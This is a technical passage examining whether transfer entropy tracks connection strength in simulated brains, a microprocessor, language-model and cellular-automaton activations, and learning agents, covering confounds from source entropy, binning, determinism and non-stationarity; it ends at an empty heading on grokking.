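Ursino and colleagues tested whether transfer entropy follows connection strength in simulated brain regions. They used neural mass models, which describe the average activity of large groups of neurons rather than each cell. Each region had four groups, one of which, the pyramidal neurons, sent signals to other regions. An S-shaped curve converted each group's input into a firing rate. The curve is flat at the bottom, where the neurons are silent, and at the top, where they fire as fast as they can.

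For each set of connections, they ran ten simulations, usually 60 seconds long, and subtracted the transfer entropy of surrogate data. With two regions joined by excitatory synapses, transfer entropy rose roughly in proportion to synaptic strength. In the Gaussian model, it rises with the square of the coupling when links are weak. Doubled transfer entropy can therefore mean twice the coupling in the simulated regions but only about 1.4 times the coupling in the Gaussian model.

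Even in favourable conditions, synapses of equal strength did not always produce equal transfer. An excitatory synapse needed a strength of about 60 to match the transfer from an inhibitory synapse with a strength of 25 to 30. A signal delay of 10 milliseconds gave less transfer than a delay of 16.5 or 23 milliseconds, so connections between neighbouring regions may look weaker than connections between distant ones. With signals of only two seconds, transfer was still significantly above the surrogate level but no longer increased with synaptic strength, so a surrogate test can detect a connection even when transfer cannot be used to compare synaptic strengths.

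Networks of three regions produced some false links. In seven of 38 simulated networks, at least one synapse had a strength of zero, but transfer between the regions it would have connected was still positive because information could travel through the third region. These values were mostly below 0.025 but rose to about 0.04 when two synapses were missing.

At the flat ends of the S-shaped curve, the firing rate hardly changes with the input. This is why transfer fell in the simulations described earlier, where Ursino and colleagues kept the synapses fixed and changed only the external input. Under strong inhibition, transfer was almost zero even with synapses of strength 40 in both directions.

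A saturated region can still have a large effect on its target. Ursino and colleagues give the example of several regions that compete until one suppresses the others. Steady, maximal output from a saturated region might decide which competitor wins, but its transfer entropy is low because that output hardly varies. Silencing the saturated region would reveal its influence, whereas slightly increasing its input would change very little. Mutual copying also combines drive with low transfer entropy, but here the cause is the source's lack of variation.

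*A comprehensive analysis of brain network complexity in task-based fMRI using entropy* cites this study to support its causal reading of transfer entropy. According to the study, however, a change in measured connectivity may reflect a change in information transmission rather than a change in the connecting network.

*Dynamic Effective Connectivity of Inter-Areal Brain Circuits* found a related dependence on the state of the system. Its simulated circuits could undergo spontaneous symmetry breaking, in which a symmetric system settles into an asymmetric pattern of activity, and transfer entropy followed that pattern. The paper presents this as a strength because its aim is to measure how areas influence each other in a given state, but the same property is a drawback for inferring the wiring.

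### A microprocessor running three games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied common neuroscience methods to a device that engineers understand completely. They recorded activity in a detailed simulation of the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip from early home computers and game consoles, while it ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

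To imitate brain recordings, they averaged transistor switching within each of five areas of the chip. Two areas were parts of the decoder, which interprets instructions, and the other three contained the status bits, the registers and the accumulator, which holds results. They measured Granger causality between pairs of areas, conditioning on the other three. For each game, they used 100 one-millisecond stretches of data and a history of 20 steps.

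The analysis correctly found that the decoder influenced the status bits and that the registers influenced the accumulator. But in Donkey Kong it also found communication between the two parts of the decoder, which work independently. In Pitfall it found no influence of the accumulator on the registers, although the chip's design includes one. The wiring was identical in all three games, so it cannot explain the differences between their diagrams.

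This is a limited test of transfer entropy because Granger causality relies on linear prediction, whereas transistors are switches. Averaging over an area also mixes the signals of many transistors with different functions. The errors could come from the measure, the averaging or the short recordings, and Jonas and Kording did not try to separate these causes. They also didn't compare the size of the Granger values with any known strength of influence. Their experiment does show that a plausible diagram of influences can be partly wrong in ways that nobody would notice without the circuit plan.

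Jonas and Kording also intervened on the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still displayed its first image. This stopped all three games for 1,560 of the transistors and just one game for another 186. Some of the 186 stopped only Donkey Kong, but they carry out general operations, such as addition, that this game happened to use. The intervention correctly identified a causal effect on the game but was a poor guide to what the transistor does.

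### Comparing conditions and comparing links

Comparing the same link in two conditions is the safer of the two comparisons, because the type of synapse and most of the surrounding wiring stay the same. But the source's entropy, the noise in the target and the neurons' operating point can all change, and each can alter transfer while the coupling stays constant. If transfer falls while these stay about the same, weaker coupling becomes a much better explanation. The ferret study measured only some of them, so it can cast doubt on the earlier conclusion about weaker connections but can't support a firm alternative.

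A comparison between links has to account for all of these factors and several more, including the number of inputs at each end, the delay and whether the connection excites or inhibits. In the networks of Novelli and colleagues, transfer varied threefold across links of equal weight, even though the model was linear and the calculation had no estimation error. When a system's wiring is unknown, a link with twice the transfer of another could easily be the weaker one.

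## Whether the corrections work for neural-network activations

In some respects, normalised transfer entropy works worse for neural networks than for brains, even though researchers can record every activation in a network without measurement error and read its wiring from the code. Neuroscientists can do neither with a brain. But a network has no obvious clock, and many of its modules compute without noise, which often leaves transfer entropy without a useful finite value.

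### What counts as time

Transfer entropy needs a past and a next state, so the analyst first has to decide which sequence of activations counts as time.

Recurrent networks are the easiest case because a module's state at one step feeds into its state at the next, so the target's own past is its earlier states. Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026) studied such a network in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance in Growing Neural Cellular Automata*. It is a grid of cells that each hold 16 numbers. All the cells share one small neural network, which computes how each cell changes from its own numbers and those of its eight neighbours. They used a history of one step because each update depends only on the previous step. Even here the past is incomplete, because they analysed one number at a time and its next value also depends on the cell's other 15.

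In a language model, the time step is often a token, the word or part of a word that the model writes next. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) had models write 100 tokens for each prompt and recorded the output of every attention head, a component that brings in information from other positions in the text. They then applied an information decomposition related to transfer entropy. When the time step is a token, a head's own past is its output at earlier tokens.

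When time is measured in tokens, much of the influence between modules has no delay. A head in layer 3 affects a head in layer 4 while the model is still processing the same token, so a lag of one token misses that path. It captures only slower paths, which exist because later tokens can attend to earlier positions and because the model reads back each token it has written. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) accordingly treats a language model as a communication channel with feedback. Through this feedback, a head in the last layer can have positive transfer entropy to a head in the first, although information within a single pass moves only from earlier layers to later ones.

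A third option is to treat the layers as time steps. Each layer has its own weights, so the update rule changes at every step, and the analyst has to average over many inputs instead of over time. In a plain feed-forward network, each layer computes its output once and has no past. Transfer entropy then reduces to mutual information, which includes everything that two layers share because they process the same input. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, do have a natural past when layers are time steps, but it causes a different problem, discussed below.

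Finally, the steps can be stages of training. Each series is then a module's responses to the same input at successive checkpoints. Training updates the source and target using the same data, so the data act as a common driver. The statistics of both series also drift as training proceeds.

A transfer entropy "from layer 3 to layer 4" can therefore be any of four quantities, and dividing each by an entropy doesn't make them comparable.

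### Zero or infinite transfer

Suppose the current states of source and target together determine the target's next state exactly, as they do when a layer computes its output from recorded inputs. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, proved that transfer entropy is then infinite if, with some probability above zero, the target's own state leaves a continuous range of possible next states. If the target's own state already determines the next one, transfer entropy is zero. It can be finite and positive only if the target's own state leaves a set of separate possible values, such as heads or tails.

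This is because specifying a point on a continuous range takes infinitely many digits. An observer of the target alone knows only the range, and the source supplies the missing digits. The same happens in the Gaussian model as the noise variance approaches zero.

Bian and Bollt compare two rules for combining a source u with a target v, both between 0 and 1. The first keeps the fractional part of u + v, and the second keeps the fractional part of 100(u + v). Knowing u and v to within 0.01 is enough to predict the next state to within 0.02 under the first rule, but gives no information about it under the second. If u and v are independent and evenly spread, transfer entropy is infinite under both rules, although one would want it to be lower under the second.

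Any finite estimate from such a system comes from the bins, added noise or the limited sample. The counting method cannot return more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of observations, which is 13.3 bits for 10,000 observations. Channel capacity, the only scheme that removed the source-entropy confound in the binary model, is also infinite for a continuous channel without noise.

Some modules in a real network meet the theorem's conditions and others don't. Whole layers that process continuous inputs, such as sensor readings, generally meet them. Dropout switches off random units during training, but each source state still leads to a finite number of possible next states, so by the same argument the transfer remains infinite. A single head among many can have finite transfer, because the other heads' contributions act as noise when we observe only that head. But the noise term in the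 Gaussian formula is then the activity of other modules, so transfer falls when they become more active, even if the link itself stays the same.

Language models are an exception in principle. There are only finitely many texts of a given length, so the activations take discrete values and transfer entropy is finite. The entropy of the text then sets the limit, rather than the wiring. Computers also store every activation with limited precision. If each number uses 16 bits, a layer of 1,000 units has an entropy of at most 16,000 bits, but this limit comes from the number format, not the coupling.

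### Added noise and bins

Adding a little noise to the target makes transfer finite, but Bian and Bollt show that transfer can still fail to rank systems. Suppose a source is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a target without memory has a next state equal to the fractional part of d times the source. With added noise spread evenly over a width ε, transfer is ln(1/ε) nats whatever d is. For ε = 0.01, it is 4.61 nats for both d = 2 and d = 100, even though the larger d scrambles the source more by magnifying small differences.

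Scrambling makes no difference because transfer entropy assumes an observer who knows the source exactly. Such an observer can predict the target to within the added noise under either rule.

In the linear Gaussian model, adding noise puts couplings in the right order, but the ratio of their transfer entropies depends on how much noise the analyst adds. With a source variance of 1, a coupling of 2 gives 2.3 times the transfer entropy of a coupling of 1 when the noise variance is 1, but only 1.15 times as much when the noise variance is 0.0001.

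Bian and Bollt propose sorting both signals into bins of the same width instead. Bins limit what the observer knows about the source as well as the target, so a scrambling rule now loses information. For the rule above, the binned transfer is ln n − ln d, where n is the number of bins, so it ranks the rules correctly. The difference in transfer between two rules does not depend on n.

The normalised value depends on the number of bins. Both signals are spread evenly over the bins, so each has an entropy equal to the logarithm of the number of bins, and normalising by source or target entropy gives the same value.

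| Bins | d | Binned transfer (nats) | Normalised transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 5.01 | 0.88 |
| 300 | 100 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 13.12 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 9.21 | 0.67 |

The normalised value approaches 1 for every d as the bins get finer, so a value of 0.67 depends on the bin width at least as much as on the rule.

For more general rules, Bian and Bollt conjecture a formula for the binned information, which they have not yet proved. With very fine bins, it should be

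ln(1/Δ) + H(target) − average of ln |slope|

where Δ is the bin width, H(target) is the target's differential entropy, and the slope is the rule's rate of change at each source value. The conjecture requires a slope of at least 1 in size everywhere. When they tried a sine-shaped rule with flatter stretches, the formula gave the wrong values but still got the trend right. Neural networks break this condition constantly, since a unit that outputs zero for all negative inputs has a slope of zero there.

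The binned measure is also confounded by source entropy. When Bian and Bollt applied the same rules to an evenly spread source and to one concentrated around 0.3, the concentrated source gave less binned information for small d. Their method helps to compare rules when the sources have the same distribution, but two layers of a trained network rarely do.

### A module that makes the whole update

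A transformer keeps a running state for each token position, and every layer adds to it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, write out the two additions. The layer first adds the output of its attention heads and then the output of its MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. If r is the running state that reaches the MLP and m is the MLP's output, the next state is

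next r = r + m

The following calculation is an illustration derived from this equation, not a published result. The MLP computes m from r alone, so anyone who knows r also knows m. Both terms in Schreiber's definition are then zero:

T(m→r) = H(next r | r) − H(next r | r, m) = 0 − 0 = 0

Suppose r is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the module rounds odd numbers up by outputting m = 1 when r is odd and m = 0 when r is even. The module makes the whole update, but the transfer entropy from m to r is zero. The source-normalised value is zero divided by 1 bit, and the target-normalised value is zero divided by zero. Causal strength, which is calculated by replacing m with 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, is 1 bit.

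Coarse recording can make transfer appear. Suppose the analyst records only whether the running state r is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or more). If r is low, the next state is low for r = 0 and high for r = 1, and m distinguishes the two cases. If r is high, it stays high. Transfer from m is now half a bit on average, and it comes entirely from the detail about r that the bins removed.

Leaving r out of the history doesn't solve the problem either. Transfer then becomes the mutual information between m and the next state, which includes any information about the next state that m shares with r. A module that added a thousandth of r to the running state would get the maximum of 2 bits, even though it would barely change the state.

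Unlike an MLP's output, attention's output at one position also depends on other positions, which the running state at that position does not fully determine. An analyst who treats layers as time and each position's complete running state as the target would therefore find zero transfer from every MLP and usually positive transfer from attention, regardless of how much each contributes to the model's answer.

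### Dividing by a differential entropy

Even where transfer entropy is finite, differential entropy is not a usable denominator for the ratios. It is not an upper bound on transfer entropy, so the ratios can't be interpreted as proportions. The table shows this for the Gaussian model with the coupling and noise variance both set to 1.

| Source variance | Source entropy (nats) | Transfer entropy (nats) | Ratio |
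|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.11 | 0.805 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 0.347 | 0.24 |
| 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.029 | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.024 | −0.31 |
| 0.01 | −0.88 | 0.005 | −0.006 |

As the variance falls from 0.06 to 0.05, the ratio rises without limit and then returns from minus infinity, while transfer entropy hardly changes. The ratio also depends on the unit of measurement. Recording the last source in a unit one tenth the size raises its variance to 1 and its entropy to 1.42 nats, which changes the ratio from −0.006 to 0.004. Dividing by the target's differential entropy instead causes the same problems, whether or not the analyst conditions on the target's past.

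This matters most for analysts who use the KSG method, because it estimates transfer entropy for continuous signals directly and provides no discrete entropy to divide by. They could instead divide by the collective transfer from all the modules that feed the target. This is a mutual information, so it cannot be negative and does not depend on the units of measurement. But it leaves out the target's own noise, so a target with only one input would always get a ratio of 1, however weak the link. In a network without noise, the collective transfer is infinite if the inputs are continuous.

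### Layer variance, bins and z-scores

Binning the activations gives entropies that are never negative, but the type of bin then determines what the denominator measures.

Suppose a unit's activations follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst uses bins 0.1 wide. The entropy is about 5.4 bits. Multiplying the activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves transfer entropy unchanged, but the activations then cover ten times as many bins. This adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to the entropy. A transfer of half a bit would fall from 9.3% to 5.8% of the source's entropy, so the analyst might report a weaker connection.

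Software often divides the observed range into a fixed number of bins instead, which removes this dependence on scale but means that one extreme value can distort the result. With eight bins from −3 to 3, the same unit has an entropy of about 2.5 bits. If a single activation reaches 30, the bins widen to include it. Nearly all the other values fall into the first two bins, and the entropy drops to about 0.6 bits.

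Equal-count bins avoid both problems, but they give every single-unit source the same entropy (3 bits with eight bins), so dividing by it corrects nothing. The joint entropy of a source with several units can still differ between sources. Two units have 6 bits if they are independent and 3 if one copies the other, so the denominator depends on how similar the units are and not on how much they vary.

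Masumori and colleagues used eight equal-count bins, fitted separately to every series and condition. In their automaton, the quietest cells fluctuated by about 0.0001 and the most active ones by about 0.01. With these bins, both kinds of cell have a measured source entropy of 3 bits, even though a cell's effect on its neighbours may depend heavily on that hundredfold difference.

Z-scoring, another common preparation, subtracts each signal's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues z-scored the activation series of every attention head so that their results would reflect patterns over time rather than the size of the activations. Z-scoring removes differences in unit of measurement, makes fixed-width bins comparable between signals, and stops signals with large values from dominating the distances in the KSG method.

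However, as with the rescaled ferret recordings, z-scoring removes the effect of amplitude from the source's entropy but not from transfer entropy. In the Gaussian model, sources with variances of 4 and 1 both have an entropy of 1.42 nats after z-scoring. Dividing by this shared value leaves the ratio of their transfer entropies at 2.3, so the confound remains in full, and comparing the source entropies no longer helps to detect it.

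Z-scoring also can't restore information that an earlier step discarded. Zhang and colleagues, like Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, first reduced each head's output vector to its length. A head whose output always has the same length but points in one of four directions can send 2 bits per token, but its recorded series would be constant.

Such studies also compare heads two at a time. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes that a full decomposition over all units is intractable. The heads left out of each pair can still act as noise or as common drivers.

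### A cellular automaton with one rule

The neural cellular automaton is a good test of how to interpret transfer entropy because every cell always follows the same rule. Masumori and colleagues trained eight models to grow a picture of a lizard from a single cell and to repair it after damage. The finished lizard had about 500 living cells. They then damaged it 100 times by setting all the cells within a small circle to zero, and analysed the first 20 steps after each injury.

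For each cell, they compared the transfer to each neighbour with the transfer from that neighbour, and combined the differences into an arrow. In undamaged lizards, the arrows pointed outwards from a few small regions where the cells fluctuated most. After an injury, arrows just outside the wound pointed towards it, while arrows further away pointed outwards. They interpret this as local correction near the wound, together with a signal that spreads to the rest of the body.

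When Masumori and colleagues repeated the analysis with four and sixteen bins, the size of the transfer changed but the pattern of the arrows stayed the same. Kirkley's approximation for unrelated signals suggests why. With 2,000 steps, it gives a bias of about 0.009 nats for four bins, 0.1 for eight and 0.9 for sixteen. The bias is the same in both directions, so subtracting one direction from the other largely removes it. The arrows were all the same length, so the agreement is only about direction and would not justify comparing the strength of two links.

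The arrows cannot show that the rule changed after the injury, because the weights stayed the same. The cells' states changed, and with them the amount of variation each cell could pass on. Differences in variation may also explain the outward arrows in undamaged lizards, since those arrows start where the fluctuations are largest. With equal-count bins, a strongly fluctuating cell's influence can still be easier to detect in its quiet neighbours than their influence is in it, even if all the cells respond to their neighbours in the same way.

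Masumori and colleagues call the arrows directed predictive asymmetries rather than evidence of direct causal transmission, because neighbouring cells take input from overlapping areas. They add that subtracting one direction's value from the other's partly cancels the effect of common drivers, but this is true only if a driver affects both cells about equally.

They also blocked the automaton's small updates outside a circle around the wound. Repair was significantly worse for radii up to 13 cells, but not for a radius of 14, which took in about 74% of the living cells. This is good evidence that small updates far from the wound contribute to repair. The experiment doesn't test whether information moves in the direction of the arrows, which would require changing one cell and observing its neighbours.

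### Entropy across the layers of a language model

The source-entropy confound would matter less if all layers had about the same entropy. Layer entropy is hard to measure, because computing differential entropy directly requires estimating a probability density in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a grid with ten cells per dimension has 10¹⁰⁰ cells.

In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. Their autoencoder turns each hidden state (the full set of activations at one layer and position) into a string of zeros and ones. It learns to keep the digits as independent as possible, so the entropy of the whole string is roughly the sum of the digits' entropies. The estimates were accurate on artificial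 data with a known entropy.

When the method was applied to Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model, using 262,144 text samples, entropy at every layer increased with the amount of preceding text and then levelled off. Deeper layers had higher entropy and levelled off later. Comparing transfer from an early layer with transfer from a late one would therefore involve sources with different entropies. If tokens are the time steps, the series is also not stationary, because entropy rises during the first part of each text.

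These entropies would be better denominators than differential entropies because they cannot be negative, but they depend on how precisely the autoencoder rebuilds the hidden state. If different texts always lead to different hidden states, then the exact entropy of a state that draws on all the preceding text equals the entropy of that text in every layer. The differences that Cho and colleagues found between layers must then reflect how much information can be recovered at the autoencoder's resolution. That amount may well be more relevant to the next module, but nobody has shown that the next module uses the state at the same resolution.

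Cho and colleagues also gave the model a task with worked examples in the prompt. With more examples, accuracy improved and the entropy of the last token's hidden state fell. They suggest that the examples help the model discard information irrelevant to the task. If the next module had never used that information, the source-normalised value would rise without any change in transfer, as it did for the ten-bit source.

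### Estimators for whole layers

Reducing a module to a single number makes transfer entropy easy to estimate but discards most of the information the module sends. Several groups have therefore trained neural networks to estimate transfer entropy between high-dimensional signals.

*TENDE* (Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to estimate transfer entropy. The model is trained to remove noise added to the target's next state, sometimes given the pasts of both the source and the target, and sometimes given only the target's. If the source's past carries extra information about the next state, the model's corrections differ between the two cases. The squared difference between them, averaged over the data and summed with suitable weights over all noise levels, gives the transfer entropy.

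Tests of the method used artificial systems whose transfer entropy could be calculated. In the hardest test, 35 independent source–target pairs formed one system with 70 dimensions and a true transfer entropy of 14.53 nats. The table gives average estimates in nats.

| Method | 10,000 observations | 50,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| TENDE, best version | 6.94 | 10.86 |
| AGM, which assumes a parametric form | 6.79 | 6.50 |
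| MINE, a neural estimator | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| NPEET, a nearest-neighbour method | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| TREET, based on a transformer | −0.63 | −1.08 |

TENDE was the most accurate and improved most with more data, but even with 50,000 observations its estimate was a quarter below the true value. In a linear system of the same size, however, its estimates were within 0.15 nats of the true value of 4.47 nats. An analyst comparing two links of this size could therefore mistake a difference in estimation error for a difference in coupling, and dividing by an entropy would not remove the error.

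Dimensions that carry no information cause errors in the other direction. When Galeano Muñoz and colleagues added 35 dimensions of pure noise to both signals in a linear system, the true transfer remained 0.128 nats. The versions of TENDE gave estimates of 0.20 to 0.25 nats, and the nearest-neighbour method gave approximately zero. A layer with many directions that the next module ignores could cause similar errors.

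TENDE also assumes stationarity, and it is slow. Estimating transfer entropy in both directions between two one-dimensional signals took about 20 minutes on an A100 GPU. At that rate, estimating it for all pairs among 100 modules would take about 69 days on one A100.

All these test systems contained noise, so each had a finite true value for the estimates to approach. Two layers of a deterministic network with continuous inputs may have no finite true value, in which case a good estimator should return ever higher values as the data increase. The rise from 6.94 to 10.86 nats shows that estimates can also keep rising when the true value is finite. An analyst would therefore find it hard to tell from the estimates alone whether the true value is finite.

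## Transfer entropy measured while a system is learning

Nearly every estimator of transfer entropy assumes stationarity, because it pools observations from the whole recording to estimate a single set of probabilities. A learning system violates this assumption because its behaviour keeps changing.

### Learners that never met

In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis measured the false positives caused by non-stationarity. They trained agents in separate runs of a game and then tested for transfer entropy between agents from different runs. These agents had never interacted, so every influence the test reported was false.

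One game was a social dilemma in which each agent chose each round whether to cooperate. It paired one learner with an agent that always defected. The other game was a coordination game in which four learners moved along a corridor and the payoff depended on how many arrived together. All the learners used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation. At first they acted entirely at random. The probability of a random action then shrank, reaching 2% at round 7,823, and stayed there until the run ended at round 12,000.

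For each of 100 random seeds, Papadopoulos and Psannis trained six separate runs and drew 20 ordered pairs of learners from them, which gave 2,000 pairs per game. They estimated transfer entropy from counts, using histories of one round, and compared each value with those from 200 shuffles of the source. A sound test at the 5% level would flag about 100 of the 2,000 pairs as significant. Their test flagged all 2,000 in the social dilemma and 1,999 in the coordination game.

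In a sample of 400 pairs from the social dilemma, the median false transfer entropy was 0.012 bits, about the size of the weaker real links between agents that did play together. A cutoff high enough to remove every false link would also have removed 21.7% of the real ones. When the analysis covered only the last 4,000 rounds, transfer entropy for the same pairs was about 0.00014 bits.

### How two independent drifts look like influence

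A simplified example shows where the false transfer comes from. Agents X and Y never interact. Each cooperates in 90% of rounds during the first half of training and in 10% during the second half, and chooses independently every time. Within either half, X's choice gives no information about Y's.

An analyst who pools the two halves no longer knows which half a round came from, but X's choice is a clue. If X cooperates, the round probably belongs to the first half, so Y will probably cooperate in the next round. Y cooperates in half of all rounds, but in 82% of the rounds that follow cooperation by X.

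Conditioning on Y's own past removes only part of this dependence. If Y cooperated in the last round, it cooperates again with probability 0.82. That probability is 0.89 if X also cooperated and 0.5 if X defected. Transfer entropy is therefore 0.09 bits in each direction, although X and Y are not coupled.

The surrogate test then marks this value as significant. Shuffling X over the whole run spreads its cooperative rounds evenly across both halves, so the shuffled X no longer indicates which half a round came from. The surrogate values are therefore close to zero, and the measured value stands out. The test is right in one sense, because X does help to predict Y in the pooled data. As Papadopoulos and Psannis put it, the statistical answer is correct but does not answer the question about structure.

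The two agents need not change in the same way. If Y went from 10% to 90% instead, X's cooperation would predict Y's defection, and transfer entropy would again be 0.09 bits. When Papadopoulos and Psannis gave the agents different starting points or rates of decay, the false-positive rate stayed at 100%, so a researcher can't avoid the problem by varying the schedule between agents. The rate also stayed at 100% when they conditioned on two past rounds of the target instead of one.

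### Separating the trend from the entropy

As the agents learned, their actions drifted and the entropy of those actions fell. In the social dilemma, entropy fell from 0.75 bits in the first third of training to 0.08 bits in the last. Either the drift or the falling entropy might have caused the false positives, and the games could not separate their effects.

Papadopoulos and Psannis therefore generated random sequences of zeros and ones, with no agents and no game, and set the probability of a 1 directly. Each row below covers 2,000 pairs of unrelated sequences.

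| Probability of a 1 | Entropy of the pooled sequence (bits) | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.50 to 0.021 | 0.468 | 100% |
| Constant at 0.0998 | 0.468 | 5.80% |
| Constant at 0.0753 | 0.385 | 5.15% |

Removing the trend while keeping the entropy fixed brought the rate back to normal. Lowering the entropy further, without a trend, made no significant difference. The trend was the cause, but the level does not have to move steadily in one direction. When each sequence wandered smoothly up and down along its own random path, the test still flagged 73% of 400 pairs.

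Dividing by an entropy does not fix this. In the example with two halves, the source-normalised value is 0.09 and the target-normalised value is 0.13, when both should be zero. The division also can't change the outcome of the surrogate test. Shuffling leaves both denominators unchanged, so each normalisation divides the measured value and all the surrogate values by the same number, which preserves their order.

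Removing a trend does not correct the source-entropy confound either. The three sources in the binary model are all stationary, yet their transfer entropies differ by a factor of about 21. The confound distorts the size of a real link, so the synthetic sequences could not show it because they had no coupling. An analyst who compares modules during training has to deal with trends and source entropy separately.

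### Four ways to treat the drift

Papadopoulos and Psannis compared several remedies. The table gives the share of 2,000 unrelated pairs that the test flagged under each remedy. The target is about 5%.

| Remedy | Social dilemma, one learner | Coordination game, four learners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00% | 99.95% |
| Circular shifts instead of shuffles | 100% | 98.2% |
| Dropping the first 8,000 rounds | 3.05% | 11.8% |
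| Conditioning on training time | 5.05% | 8.55% |
| Shuffling within blocks of training time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

A circular shift slides the source's series along and moves the part that falls off the end to the beginning. This preserves the source's trend but moves its steep part away from the steep part of the target's trend. When two agents are on the same schedule, their trends overlap most with no shift, so the shifted surrogates tend to score lower than the real pair.

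Dropping the early rounds removes the period in which exploration was changing. In the social dilemma, this was enough to keep the false-positive rate below 5%. The rate was as low as 3.05% because the agents rarely cooperated by then, which makes the test less likely to flag anything. Stationary random sequences with equally few 1s gave 2.65%. In the coordination game, waiting longer did not help, and the false-positive rate was 8.1% in the middle third of training and 11.8% in the last. A standard test for stationarity accepted 95.7% of the late series in the social dilemma but only 56.8% in the coordination game, so many agents in the coordination game were still changing. Papadopoulos and Psannis hypothesise that the four learners kept adapting to one another.

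To condition on training time, they divided each run into 32 blocks of 375 rounds and added the block number to the target's past in the formula. They shuffled the source only within each block. In the two-halves example, treating each half as a block gives the correct transfer entropy of zero.

The last remedy changes only the shuffling. If the analyst shuffles X separately within each half, the shuffled X indicates the half as well as the real X does. The surrogates then also score about 0.09 bits, and the measured value no longer stands out. Of the four remedies, only this one brought both games close to 5%, and Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend trying it first. It corrects the test but not the measured value, so anyone who reports the 0.09 bits as a strength of connection still has to subtract the mean of these surrogates.

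A further experiment limits the recommendation. The two games differed in the number of learners as well as in their rules, so Papadopoulos and Psannis repeated the social dilemma with four learners. All three of the better remedies failed. The rate was 8.20% after dropping the early rounds, 9.80% with shuffling within blocks, and 20.25% with conditioning on training time. The difference between the first two was not significant. Most of the apparent difference between the games came from the number of learners.

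The blocks also have to be short enough that the statistics barely change within each one. For the slow drift in the social dilemma, any number of blocks from 16 to 256 worked about equally well, while eight blocks gave a rate of 16.5% and four gave 78%. When Papadopoulos and Psannis made synthetic sequences change noticeably within a block, the rate rose from 6.5% to 31.75%. An analyst who doesn't know how fast a module's statistics change cannot tell whether the blocks are short enough.

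People who study networks are likely to think of three other approaches. Conditioning on one or two other drifting agents, as multivariate transfer entropy would, left the rate at 100%. Replacing each value by its change from the previous round gave a rate of 5.0%, but this measures transfer between changes in behaviour, which is a different quantity. The third approach is to train many copies, estimate transfer entropy across copies at the same round, and average over rounds, so that early and late data never mix. This flagged one pair in 30 in the social dilemma and two in 30 in the coordination game. It needed 50 copies for the first and 30 for the second, which would take a lot of computation for large networks.

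### Whether the remedies still find real links

A low false-positive rate does not show that a test can detect real links, so Papadopoulos and Psannis also added links of known strength to the unrelated pairs from the social dilemma. They made each target copy its source's previous action with a small probability. The table shows how many of 200 pairs each procedure then flagged.

| Probability of copying | No remedy | Early rounds dropped | Conditioned on time | Shuffled within blocks |
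|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.5% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 26.5% | 21.0% | 39.5% |
| 0.04 | 100% | 48.5% | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| 0.08 | 100% | 82.0% | 98.0% | 100% |

The untreated test gives the same result whether or not a link exists, so a positive result is not evidence of a link. Of the three remedies, shuffling within blocks detected the most links. In the coordination game, it detected 89% of links at a copying probability of 0.04, compared with 61% for conditioning on time. All three missed most of the weakest links, so a negative result is poor evidence that two modules are unconnected.

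Dropping the early rounds to correct for drift reduces sensitivity because it leaves only a third of the data, and because the source's average entropy in that third is 0.08 bits, compared with 0.42 bits over the full run. The same copying rule therefore transfers less information in the late rounds, so the correction makes the source-entropy confound worse. A researcher who compared early and late training after removing the trend from each period might still mistake this loss of entropy for a weaker connection.

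The ranking of the remedies reversed for a link that acted slowly. Papadopoulos and Psannis ran the social dilemma with added agents that ignored everything they observed but still cooperated less over time. Nothing could influence these agents, yet without a remedy the test flagged 93.8% of the links from learners to them and 100% of the links among them, all within a single run. The links from these agents to the learners were real, because the learners could see how many agents had cooperated. The test detected 57.5% of these links with the early rounds dropped and 43.2% with shuffling within blocks.

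The influence acted through the same slow decline that the within-block shuffles preserve, so the surrogates contained it too. If one module of a network in training affects how another develops over thousands of updates, correcting for slow drift may remove that effect.

### Agents with neural networks

Table-based learners are much simpler than neural networks, so Papadopoulos and Psannis repeated part of the experiment with DQN agents, which use a neural network in place of the table. The full series again gave false positives in all 200 pairs, and dropping the early rounds reduced the rate to 1.5%.

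They also fixed the probability of a random action at 2% from the first round, which removed the exploration schedule. The false positive rate over the full series was still 23.5% for the table-based learners and 44.0% for the DQN agents. Learning itself makes behaviour drift, apparently more in the agents with networks. This is a problem for anyone analysing activations, because they usually have no exploration schedule to show when the worst of the drift is over.

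The failure also occurs with continuous actions and a nearest-neighbour estimator, where the untreated test flagged 39 of 40 unrelated pairs. The remedies reduced this to between 4 and 9 pairs, though 40 pairs are too few to rank the remedies.

None of these experiments measured transfer between the layers of a network. However, the failure occurred because the distributions of both signals changed over the period analysed, and the same will nearly always be true of two modules of a network in training.

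### A tensor network during grokking

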